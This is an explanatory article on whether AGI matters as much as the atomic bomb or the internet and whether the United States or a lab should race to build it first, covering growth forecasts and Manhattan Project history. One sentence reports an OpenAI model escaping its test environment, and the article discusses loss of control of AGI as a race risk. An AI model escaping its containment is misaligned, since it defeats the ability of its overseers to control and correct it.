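# Is AGI as consequential as the atomic bomb or the internet, and should someone try to build it first?

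## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Many of the people who build or regulate AI expect it to matter as much as the atomic bomb, the internet or the Industrial Revolution. Some of them also conclude that one particular country or company should build it first, because that developer would use the lead better than its rivals would. The most prominent backers of this leading-developer strategy are American officials who want the United States to build AGI before China does. Critics answer that trying to be first creates its own dangers, including careless engineering, war between states, and AI that nobody can correct or stop.

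The two camps often agree about how much AGI would matter. They disagree about what follows from that.

### Terms

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use the definition of AGI above. They reserve the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. They suggest that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of fieldmice.

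Writers on the subject tend to treat AGI and ASI as the same thing, with some justification. In their 2020 workshop paper *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas point out that a machine with human-level understanding would keep the advantages computers already have. A program that could read English at a high-school level, for example, could also memorize all of Wikipedia. So a machine that reached human level in every area would already be well past it in many of them. Another reason to group them is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems, so that progress becomes much faster. ASI might follow AGI quickly if the loop is strong, but if it is weak, AGI might stay near human level for years, and much of the case for hurrying would weaken.

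Transformative AI is any AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or Industrial Revolution, however it works. A collection of narrow systems that together automated most factories and laboratories would count, even if none of them could hold a conversation. An AGI might not count if it cost too much to run widely.

Developers are in a race when each speeds up because it fears that another will reach AGI first. Two laboratories can work hard on the same product without racing in this sense. Whether a race exists therefore depends partly on what people believe, and one side may believe in the race more strongly than the other. Rendall and colleagues find that the narrative of a race has taken hold in the United States, while China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence.

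### Five premises

Advocates rarely lay out the case for being first as a formal argument. In full, it has five premises:

1. AGI would change the world as much as the greatest earlier technologies did.
2. Someone will build AGI whatever any one country or company does.
3. Whoever builds it first gains a lasting advantage.
4. The proposed developer would use that advantage better than its rivals would.
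5. Trying to be first does not add more danger than it removes.

The conclusion is that the proposed developer should try to build AGI first.

Most of this argument appears in one short interview. In February 2025, Axios (2025) spoke to Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver, two members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and had recently called for a national AGI program. Kuiken thought AGI was "the direction that everyone is headed", which is premise 2. He also thought it "critical for the United States to be the first mover", which assumes premise 3, though he didn't say how long the advantage would last. When the interviewer asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, which is a question about premise 5, Kuiken responded with premise 4: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He added only that there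 were "definitely risks along the way".

The conclusion depends on every one of the premises. If AGI were only a modest improvement on existing software, no government would have reason to start a crash program to build it. If nobody else were going to build AGI, a country that feared a rival's AGI could avoid the danger by not building it either, and rushing would create the technology it feared. If the leader's advantage lasted only a few months, being first would give a country little beyond that brief lead.

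Only premise 4 singles out a developer. Premises 1 to 3 apply equally to China and the United States, so an official in either country who accepts them and trusts his own government more than the other has the same reason to hurry. This makes premise 5 harder to defend, because haste on one side gives the other a reason to go faster. Rendall and colleagues think premise 5 is false for the United States. They argue that at most one country can win a race, and it might be China; that the race could start a war; and that the winner could lose control of what it had built. The physicist Max Tegmark calls such a race suicidal.

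A rough inequality shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that a worse rival would reach AGI first with probability p₀ if the favored developer made no special effort, and that the effort lowers this to p₁. Suppose also that the effort raises the probability of a catastrophe for everyone, such as war or loss of control, from q₀ to q₁. Let L be the harm if the rival comes first and C the harm of the catastrophe. Then the effort is worth making only if

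(p₀ − p₁) × L > (q₁ − q₀) × C

Premise 2 implies that p₀ is not negligible. Premises 3 and 4 make L large, since a rival's victory does little harm if the lead soon vanishes or if the rival would behave just as well. Premise 5 is the claim that the right-hand side does not outweigh the left. In an invented example, the effort cuts the rival's chance of winning from 50% to 30% and raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10%. The effort is then worth making only if the catastrophe is less than four times as bad as the rival's victory. Two people who agree about every probability could still disagree about this ratio. Someone who regards a Chinese lead as a long setback and loss of control as permanent will put it far above four, while someone who expects a Chinese lead to end in permanent dictatorship may put it near one.

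### Why the scale of AGI settles so little

Premise 1 affects both sides of that inequality, because the more consequential a technology is, the worse it is to hurry or hold back by mistake. If AGI mattered ten times as much, L and C would each grow roughly tenfold, and the balance between them would stay the same.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that the nuclear analogy for AI has won out over electricity, the Industrial Revolution and some fifty others. She finds it behind calls to build AI quickly through a new Manhattan Project, the wartime American program that built the atomic bomb. She also finds it behind proposals for international oversight, which would borrow from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty or set up an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

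In July 2026, Donald Trump told the Daily Signal that AI was "bigger than the internet ever was". In the same reply, he said he was "looking at controls" but did not want restrictions under which "all of a sudden we come in second to China". He was speaking after what Mitchell (2026), in her Daily Signal article *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*, described as an OpenAI model's escape from its test environment and more than 17,000 cyberattacks.

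Timing matters too. Levin and Maas observe that the United States could have put 40% of its national income into military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still have had no bomb by 1935. The basic science was immature, so nobody knew which smaller problems to spend the money on. An atomic bomb would have been just as consequential in 1932 as in 1942, but by 1942 physicists had a list of engineering tasks that many teams could work on at once, so more money could speed up the work.

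Some researchers accept the stakes but commit to neither course. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a strategy from RAND, an American policy research organization, whose researchers take superintelligence seriously and think nobody yet knows the best path to it. They want the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, including on ways to see what foreign and domestic AI systems can do, technology for verifying possible agreements, and plans for a crisis. They still want geopolitical advantage for the United States, alongside humanity's survival.

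### A country or a company

The argument has a national version and a corporate one, which differ most over premise 4. In the national version, a democracy deserves to lead because it would do less harm with AGI than a dictatorship would. In the corporate version, the leader should be a safety-minded laboratory, because it would take precautions that its competitors would skip. The founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, reasoned roughly this way about their own companies.

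The national and corporate versions of the argument can conflict. If a careless American laboratory reached AGI a month before a careful American one, that would satisfy a supporter of the national version but not a supporter of the corporate version. Premise 2 also differs between the versions. A company's rivals include firms under the same law, and one government could in principle stop all of those firms at once, but no American statute can stop a laboratory in Beijing. Premise 3 is weaker for a company, because its government can regulate it, commandeer its products or take it over.

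In practice, advocates mix the versions. Kuiken noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program both relied on contracts with industry, and he expected an AGI program to do the same. Companies also use the national argument. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) committed the company he heads to advancing America's lead in "powerful and beneficial AI". Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company can gain from light regulation and federal contracts whether or not the national argument is sound, so these endorsements are weak evidence for it.

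### From the "last invention" to "whoever wins AI, wins"

The idea that AGI would be more consequential than any earlier technology is older than any national plan to build it. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1965 that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided that the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His claim is nearly the same as premise 1, and his condition reflects a concern about premise 5.

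Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the classic statement of premise 3 in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether the leading project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder overrule all rivals, including nuclear-armed states. He wrote that such a lead would make "complete world domination" possible.

A few years later, the Manhattan Project had become a common comparison for AI projects. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, an essay from about 2019, Martin and Halina found calls for a similar crash effort in AI "thick on the ground". People applied the comparison to AGI work at Google-owned DeepMind and to military projects. Martin and Halina thought it mostly wrong, but they described its logic well: AI could transform society as nuclear weapons did, whoever masters it first will have a massive head start,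 and so no expense is too great. This version of the argument goes directly from premises 1 and 3 to the conclusion. They also quoted Vladimir Putin's statement that the country that leads in AI will be "the ruler of the world".

Governments were slower to act. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on a program that Levin and Maas count as an early pursuit of AGI, and they think it badly misjudged how near the goal was. In 2020 they saw little sign that either the United States or China feared that the other would achieve a strategic surprise with AGI.

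The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, released on 19 November 2024, put AGI first among its recommendations. The commissioners recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defense purchasing. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, although the vote covered 32 recommendations on subjects from import duties to biotechnology. They did not estimate the cost of the AGI program. For comparison, Levin and Maas had estimated that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American national income at their peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy.

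The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match or exceed humans in every cognitive domain, and added that these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That addition describes something much closer to ASI. It is far easier to believe in a lasting advantage from superintelligence than from a machine that matches a good professional, so the definition makes premise 3 seem more plausible without an argument for it.

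The same day, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a freelance journalist who writes the *Obsolete* newsletter called the basis for the recommendation "threadbare". In a later account to Axios, Kuiken said he had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. This does not really answer the objection, because it is a reason for vigilance whether or not China was racing toward AGI.

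At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called on 28 February 2025 for a "Manhattan Project 2", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. The radio station WPLN reported him saying it was critical "that the United States wins this race". He announced a narrower plan, for the department to promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI. He was there for a working session of more than 1,000 government scientists and OpenAI employees. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) includes statements from Wright, two members of Congress and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

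The language of Trump's Genesis Mission order of 24 November 2025 also goes further than its content. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the Federal Register text of the order, describes a "race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but the project it sets up is a computing platform for science. It directed the energy secretary to bring together federal supercomputers, datasets and AI models, list at least 20 research challenges within 60 days in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them within 270 days, if Congress had provided the money. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gave the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American research. The order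 does not mention AGI, so although it is good evidence that the White House likes the Manhattan Project comparison, it is poor evidence that the White House has adopted the Commission's plan.

By September 2026, Trump had reduced the case to a slogan, "whoever wins AI, wins". *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (Bolt, 2026) reported the slogan and expressed approval of his optimism only in the headline. Around the same time, he belittled Amodei and dismissed the idea of a slowdown, according to *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (Chitwood, 2026). The slogan restates premise 3 without the reasons for it, and doesn't specify what the winner would win or for how long.

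On 4 October 2026 Adam Tooze, a contributing editor of the *Financial Times*, rejected a popular comparison in the title of a column, *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"* (2026, title translated). On 19 November Croxton reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year, because AI was already speeding up research. Rendall and colleagues report that only three years earlier, the estimate from a survey of 2,778 experts was a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Amodei has also published a second essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly round-up *AI #197*, Amodei sets out five things that AI legislation should include and describes steps that Anthropic has taken on its own.

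## What does the comparison with the internet and the Industrial Revolution show?

The claim that AGI would matter as much as the internet or the Industrial Revolution is hard to test until someone specifies what to measure. It could mean that the economy would grow as fast as it did then, that people would adopt AGI as quickly, that AGI would change as many kinds of work, or that its effects would be as hard to undo.

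How consequential a technology looks depends on which of these measures is used. The internet reached most people in rich countries within about fifteen years of the first popular web browser, but American productivity growth was faster for only about a decade after 1995. The Industrial Revolution was slower. Most economic historians put growth in British income per person between 1760 and 1830 at well under 1% a year. It was a turning point because growth then continued for two centuries and spread to most of the world, which had never happened before.

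Growth figures do not show whether a change can be undone, which is the question most relevant to whether to hurry. A country can catch up after adopting electricity ten years late, but it may not be able to recover if it loses control of its AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a 2024 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman. In that model, a society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually if its harms are uncertain and the people who profit from it do not bear all of them.

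### Why the gains from electricity and computers came late

Economists class steam power, electricity, computers and the internet as general-purpose technologies. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists three features of such technologies and finds them all in AI: they apply in many industries, they keep improving, and they depend on and encourage other innovations. General-purpose technologies pay off slowly, mostly because they depend on other innovations and people need time to rebuild other things around them.

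Electric motors are the standard example. An early motor often just replaced a factory's steam engine. It turned the same overhead shafts and belts, so the machines had to stay where the shafts were, and the owner saved little more than fuel. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, since they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and build cheaper single-story factories. Few owners would tear down a working factory to do this, so the change took about forty years.

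The economic historian Paul David made the comparison with computers in 1990. Three years earlier, the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) concludes from David's work that general-purpose technologies need decades of complementary investment. It also cites a 2000 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, who found that firms gained three to five times as much from computers if they also let more employees make decisions.

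Some of the delay comes from how statisticians measure productivity. Suppose a firm with 100 workers assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures around a new technology. The firm pays the same wages and sells about 10% less, so its measured productivity falls. The new procedures are a valuable asset, but they do not appear in the accounts as output. Later the ten workers return to their old jobs, the new procedures raise output, and measured productivity jumps. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) applies their argument to AI and concludes that spending on AI and data centers is necessary for growth but does not prove that growth will come.

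### What a growth rate means

American GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947, and productivity by about 2%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Forecasts for advanced AI range from almost no change in these rates to growth of 30% a year or more, a difference that compounds every year.

| Growth per year | Size of the economy after ten years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
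| 2% | 1.2 times | 35 years |
| 3.5% | 1.4 times | 20 years |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 7.3 years |
| 30% | about 14 times | 2.6 years |

At 2%, a child born today would be 35 before the economy had doubled. At 30%, it would double before the child turned three.

Growth of 30% a year is a common threshold for "explosive" growth, and no large economy has ever sustained anything close to it. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports that in 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI and growth, put the probability that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach that rate by 2100 at more than 30%. Comparisons with the internet and the Industrial Revolution therefore both understate what the boldest forecasters expect.

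### The low estimates

Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known low estimate. He calculated in 2024 that AI would add between 1.1% and 1.6% to American GDP over ten years. His method multiplies the share of economic activity that AI affects by the average cost saving. Research he drew on found that AI might affect about 20% of job tasks, and he judged firms could profitably automate only about a quarter of those, or 5% of all tasks.

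His estimate has changed little since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported in June that Acemoglu expected total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, to rise by roughly 0.55% over a decade. A gain of 0.55% from 5% of tasks implies an average saving of about 11% on each task.

More generous inputs would raise the total but would not produce explosive growth. If AI affected half of all activity and halved its cost, the same multiplication would give a gain of about 25% over the decade, or a little over 2% a year. The method counts savings on work that people already do. Each saving raises output once, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that AI could speed up the discovery of further savings.

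Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that for huge gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. So his figure is a forecast for a decade without AGI, and someone who believes premise 1 could accept it. The same is true of the forecast in Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which builds on his method. Its modelers count a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, and they base their estimate of the savings on studies of firms that have already adopted such tools.

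Other economists stay cautious even when asked to assume very capable AI. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave, on average, a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% overall. The extra percentage point would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. Growth at that rate resembles a good period in recent American history more than a new industrial revolution. These economists must believe that something other than AI's abilities will limit growth.

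In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from adoption by people and organizations. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital still has to test it, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, especially where errors are dangerous. They also class electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean trivial. Their forecast assumes that people and institutions will continue to set the pace of adoption.

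Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon and Paul Scharre, who study international security, have a similar doubt, because even the most brilliant idea still has to get through procurement and production. The technology analyst Benedict Evans reached a similar view for a different reason in *Ways to think about AGI* (2024). He observed that people stop calling a machine intelligent once it works, and he expected the current systems to end up as "just" more software. He acknowledged that nobody can prove this. The engineers of the Apollo program could calculate whether a rocket would reach the moon, but AI researchers have no theory they can use to work out how far away general intelligence is. Evans thought this was why people discussing AGI keep using analogies.

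### The high estimates

The high estimates begin from the possibility that Acemoglu's calculation leaves out, that AI will do research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They use a standard equation from growth theory:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

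S is the total research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

Over the past century, research effort has grown by about 4% a year. When effort grows steadily, the equation implies that technology grows at λ/β times that rate, or 1.25% a year. To get a century's progress in a decade, technology must grow ten times as fast. Research effort must first jump by a factor of about 21.5, because duplication wastes part of any increase, and then grow by 40% a year to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Together, the initial jump and ten years of growth multiply research effort by about 620.

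The number of human researchers cannot grow that fast, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI research capacity could easily grow faster. They estimate that it is growing about 25-fold a year, through better training and more computers to run the models. In their conservative scenario, growth slows to fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers. Research effort then rises ten-million-fold in a decade, and the equation gives more than 300 years of progress.

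The argument depends on the assumption that AI can substitute for human researchers, and that multiplying computing power is like multiplying the number of researchers by a similar amount. Experiments are an obvious difficulty. If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those are clinical trials that can't be shortened, it would still take six years even if AI did everything else instantly. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics and computer science would advance anyway, and that AI could design far better experiments and replace some with simulations. To allow for these obstacles, they raise the required increase in research effort to 10,000 times, which is still far below ten million.

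Their apparently enormous margin depends on the form of the equation. They concede in a footnote that it nearly disappears if each doubling of research effort adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. In that case, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises technological growth to 19.6% a year, not far above the 15% they would need in that version of the model. Effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade, so by the same formula growth would average nearer 11% over the ten years, which is too low. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the same point. Extra researchers help only if someone can split the research into useful pieces, carry them out at the same time and combine the results. The usual models assume this can go on without limit. Epoch AI's researcher finds that implausible, though he still thinks automated research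 would probably produce a technological explosion.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add a second feedback loop, in which robots build the factories that build robots. If an automated factory could produce a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of the factories were doing so, the number of factories would double about every two and a half years. That is slightly faster than the 30% line in the table. The example assumes that robots can replace nearly all manual workers and that governments permit construction on this scale. It also concerns physical production, which could grow much faster than GDP. Farming, for example, became far more productive in the twentieth century but shrank to less than 1% of the American economy, because people did not want to eat proportionally more.

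In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model how progress in one field raises productivity in others. Growth becomes explosive in their model if these technological effects, together with the extra money that growth provides for research, outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, they automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. The infinite growth rate is not a literal forecast, because it means the model has left something out, such as the supply of energy. But the simulation shows that very little automation outside software may be needed to start the process. The result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough, so the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is largely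 about how fast that will happen.

AI researchers are divided. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked them how likely it is that one argument is broadly correct, namely that automated research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was 41–60%. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The typical respondent therefore took the possibility seriously but expected a slower change. The respondents are mainly experts in AI, but much of the question concerns factories, trials and institutions.

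### What the figures for 2026 show

Businesses have adopted AI quickly but have so far seen little measurable gain. In a February talk summarized by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), the economist Nick Bloom described surveys of business executives in which 78% of firms used some form of AI and 69% of executives used it for at least an hour a week. Yet 91% of respondents reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. On average, respondents thought AI had added a total of 0.24% to their sales over that period, and they expected it to add 2.25% over the next three years. Managers may be too optimistic about a fashionable technology, although Bloom's team finds that their sales forecasts have been fairly accurate.

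The internet spread more slowly at a comparable age. The US Census Bureau found that 18% of American households had internet access at home in October 1997, four years after the Mosaic browser made the web easy to use. Bloom's surveys, published a little over three years after ChatGPT appeared, covered firms rather than households, so the figures show only that AI has had a fast start. AI also had an advantage because people could use chatbots on computers and connections they already had, while early internet users often had to buy a computer and a modem.

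Studies of particular jobs find larger effects. *The Innovation Tax* cites a study of call-center workers whose productivity rose by 14% with an AI assistant, mostly because less experienced staff improved. Answering customers' questions is a well-defined task, and Acemoglu complains that researchers mostly study such tasks, on which AI does best. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that productivity gains like this do not automatically add up to profits across the economy.

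AI's effect on productivity may now be visible in national figures too. Alex Imas originally wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains in individual workplaces were not yet visible in aggregate data. He changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to American productivity figures, which he took as an early sign of gains from AI. One revision is weak evidence, because productivity also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI.

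None of this is strong evidence for or against premise 1. Productivity figures should be weak now if AI is a useful but limited tool, but also if it is a technology like electricity, because firms are still reorganizing. An explosion set off by AGI would begin after AI could replace researchers, so office software in 2026 is a poor guide to it. Slow growth ten years after firms adopted AGI would be much stronger evidence against the high estimates.

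### What being first brought

Even if AGI proved as important as electricity, premise 3 would not follow. Countries have often gained more from a technology than the country that invented it. Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web at CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva, but the largest internet companies grew up in the United States and China. Companies have also lost early leads. Netscape sold the leading web browser in 1995 but lost most of the market to Microsoft within a few years.

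Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has turned this observation into a theory of how great powers rise. Meacci (2025), in a review of Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, explains that Ding puts more weight on how well a country spreads general-purpose technologies across many industries than on whether it invents and dominates a new one. On the conventional view, the profits from dominating a new industry let a country pull ahead of its rivals. To spread technologies widely, a country needs many ordinary engineers and the schools to train them more than it needs a few brilliant inventors.

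Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) notes that Ding tests the idea on Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers because its manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another. A century later, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and many kinds of computer chip. Many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy, but American firms used computers more widely, and Japan fell back. These few cases cannot prove a general law, and each country differed from its rivals in many other ways, but they do count against the view that a country can become the leading economy just by leading the most advanced industry.

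If AGI follows this pattern, a government that wants economic power should spend less on reaching it first and more on training people to use it. Commentators disagree about which country would then be ahead. Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief agrees that the advantage goes to whoever spreads AI first, but argues that China is ahead, citing its 54% share of the world's industrial robot installations and more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Neither figure settles the question, because China has the world's largest manufacturing sector and would buy many robots anyway, and a download does not show that anybody did useful work with the model. Acemoglu also thinks China is ahead at using AI in manufacturing and commerce, but behind in language models.

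Advocates of being first can answer that AGI would not follow Ding's pattern. People had to improve the steam engine and reorganize mills around it, and other countries had time to copy them. AGI could do research, rewrite a firm's software and plan its new factories, so it might supply many of the complementary innovations that took time to develop for earlier technologies. If progress ran ten times faster than usual, a one-year lead would equal ten years of ordinary progress. Ding's cases cannot rule this out, because none of the technologies he studied could invent things.

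But AGI would not speed everything up equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare its effect to a century of normal technological change in which people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Officials would still need time to understand proposals, and laws would still require notice and hearings. The American drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice. Delays like these could decide which country gained most. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that any country that waived its permit rules and grew as fast as it could would soon hold most of the world's industry. That country might not be the one that invented AGI. If the inventor took three years to approve each power station, a rival that got the technology a year later but started building immediately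 could overtake it.

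## What does the comparison with the atomic bomb show?

The atomic bomb supports the argument for being first much better than electricity or the internet does. The United States paid for a crash program because it feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, and it was then the only country with the bomb for four years. Some AI executives see a parallel with their own work. According to the news site Minval Politika's Russian version of a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, Amodei recommends Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his employees and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the chain reaction behind the bomb.

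Advocates of being first get less support from the details than from this outline.

### From Szilard's fear to the Manhattan Project

In 1933 Szilard, a Hungarian refugee from Nazi Germany, realized that if a neutron striking an atom released more neutrons, each could strike another atom, and the reaction would grow exponentially. He saw that this might be used in a bomb and told very few people. In December 1938, the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, which turned out to release the neutrons that Szilard's idea needed. By the end of April 1939, the German war office had a secret nuclear project (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

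That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to write. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them. Posner (2026) writes in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* that the letter triggered the Manhattan Project, but Ord's chronology suggests it mattered much less. For three years, a slow committee with little money ran the American effort. In 1941 its head received a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, and he filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The program grew only after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

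The Army put Leslie Groves in charge of the atomic bomb project in September 1942. The United States had spent about $15 million on the bomb in the previous three years, and it spent about $1.8 billion in the next three. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. The whole program cost only as much as nine days of the war.

Much of the expense came from hurrying. Barak (2023), in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, observes that when the managers had several methods to choose from, they usually paid for all of them at once in case some failed. They built a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb by different processes, and the United States dropped both on Japan, three days apart.

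### Compton and the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller, a physicist working with J. Robert Oppenheimer, noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever existed on Earth. He worried that the heat might set off nuclear fusion in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. As Ord quotes him, Compton recalled thinking it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any chance of ending the human race. The physicists then did more careful calculations and concluded that a runaway reaction was impossible.

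The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had checked the calculations, insisted there had never been any chance. Still, Buck's figure gives an idea of how Compton weighed L, the harm of a rival's victory, against C, the harm of a catastrophe for everyone. Suppose he thought the project would cut the chance of a Nazi monopoly by ten percentage points. A limit of three in a million would then mean he considered the end of humanity about 33,000 times as bad as that monopoly.

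This episode is the best precedent in the history of the bomb for premise 5, the claim that trying to be first does not add more danger than it removes. During a war, with Hitler as the rival, scientists checked for a catastrophe and a senior official was prepared to stop. But Ord points out that they checked in secret, with no outside review, and had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. American bomb designers later got a similar calculation badly wrong. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded about three times as much because a form of lithium they had treated as inert reacted.

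Physicists could also work out the answer to Teller's question from known laws, but AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating the chance of losing control of AGI. An official who adopted Compton's limit for AGI would therefore have no way to show that a project met it.

### The missing German bomb

In June 1942, a few months before Groves took over, German leaders decided against a crash program to build a bomb. Their physicists thought it would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country was short of materials and labor. The leaders could have decided otherwise. Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb, and in April 1942 its reactor experiments were about three months ahead of the American ones. But the Nazis had driven out many of the best physicists, and those who remained had wrongly rejected graphite as a reactor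 material. They relied instead on heavy water from a Norwegian plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged, and they never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

The Americans and British knew little of this at the time. Ord finds it puzzling that they did so little spying on the program they feared most. American agents raced ahead of the troops to look for it only after the Normandy landings. In November 1944 they found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one.

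Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, resigned after a British colleague told him in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason. According to Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to keep him from telling his colleagues why he was leaving. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled that those who stayed most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason. Others wanted to finish the bomb for use against Japan, or feared for their careers. The project therefore continued after the fear that started it had gone. Anyone who supports a crash program for AGI on condition that it stops if the rival turns out not to be competing should expect it to be similarly hard to stop.

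### What the monopoly bought

Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945, nine days after the Hiroshima bomb and six days after Nagasaki. The Soviet Union had invaded Manchuria on the day of the Nagasaki attack, and historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the invasion mattered more to the emperor and his ministers.

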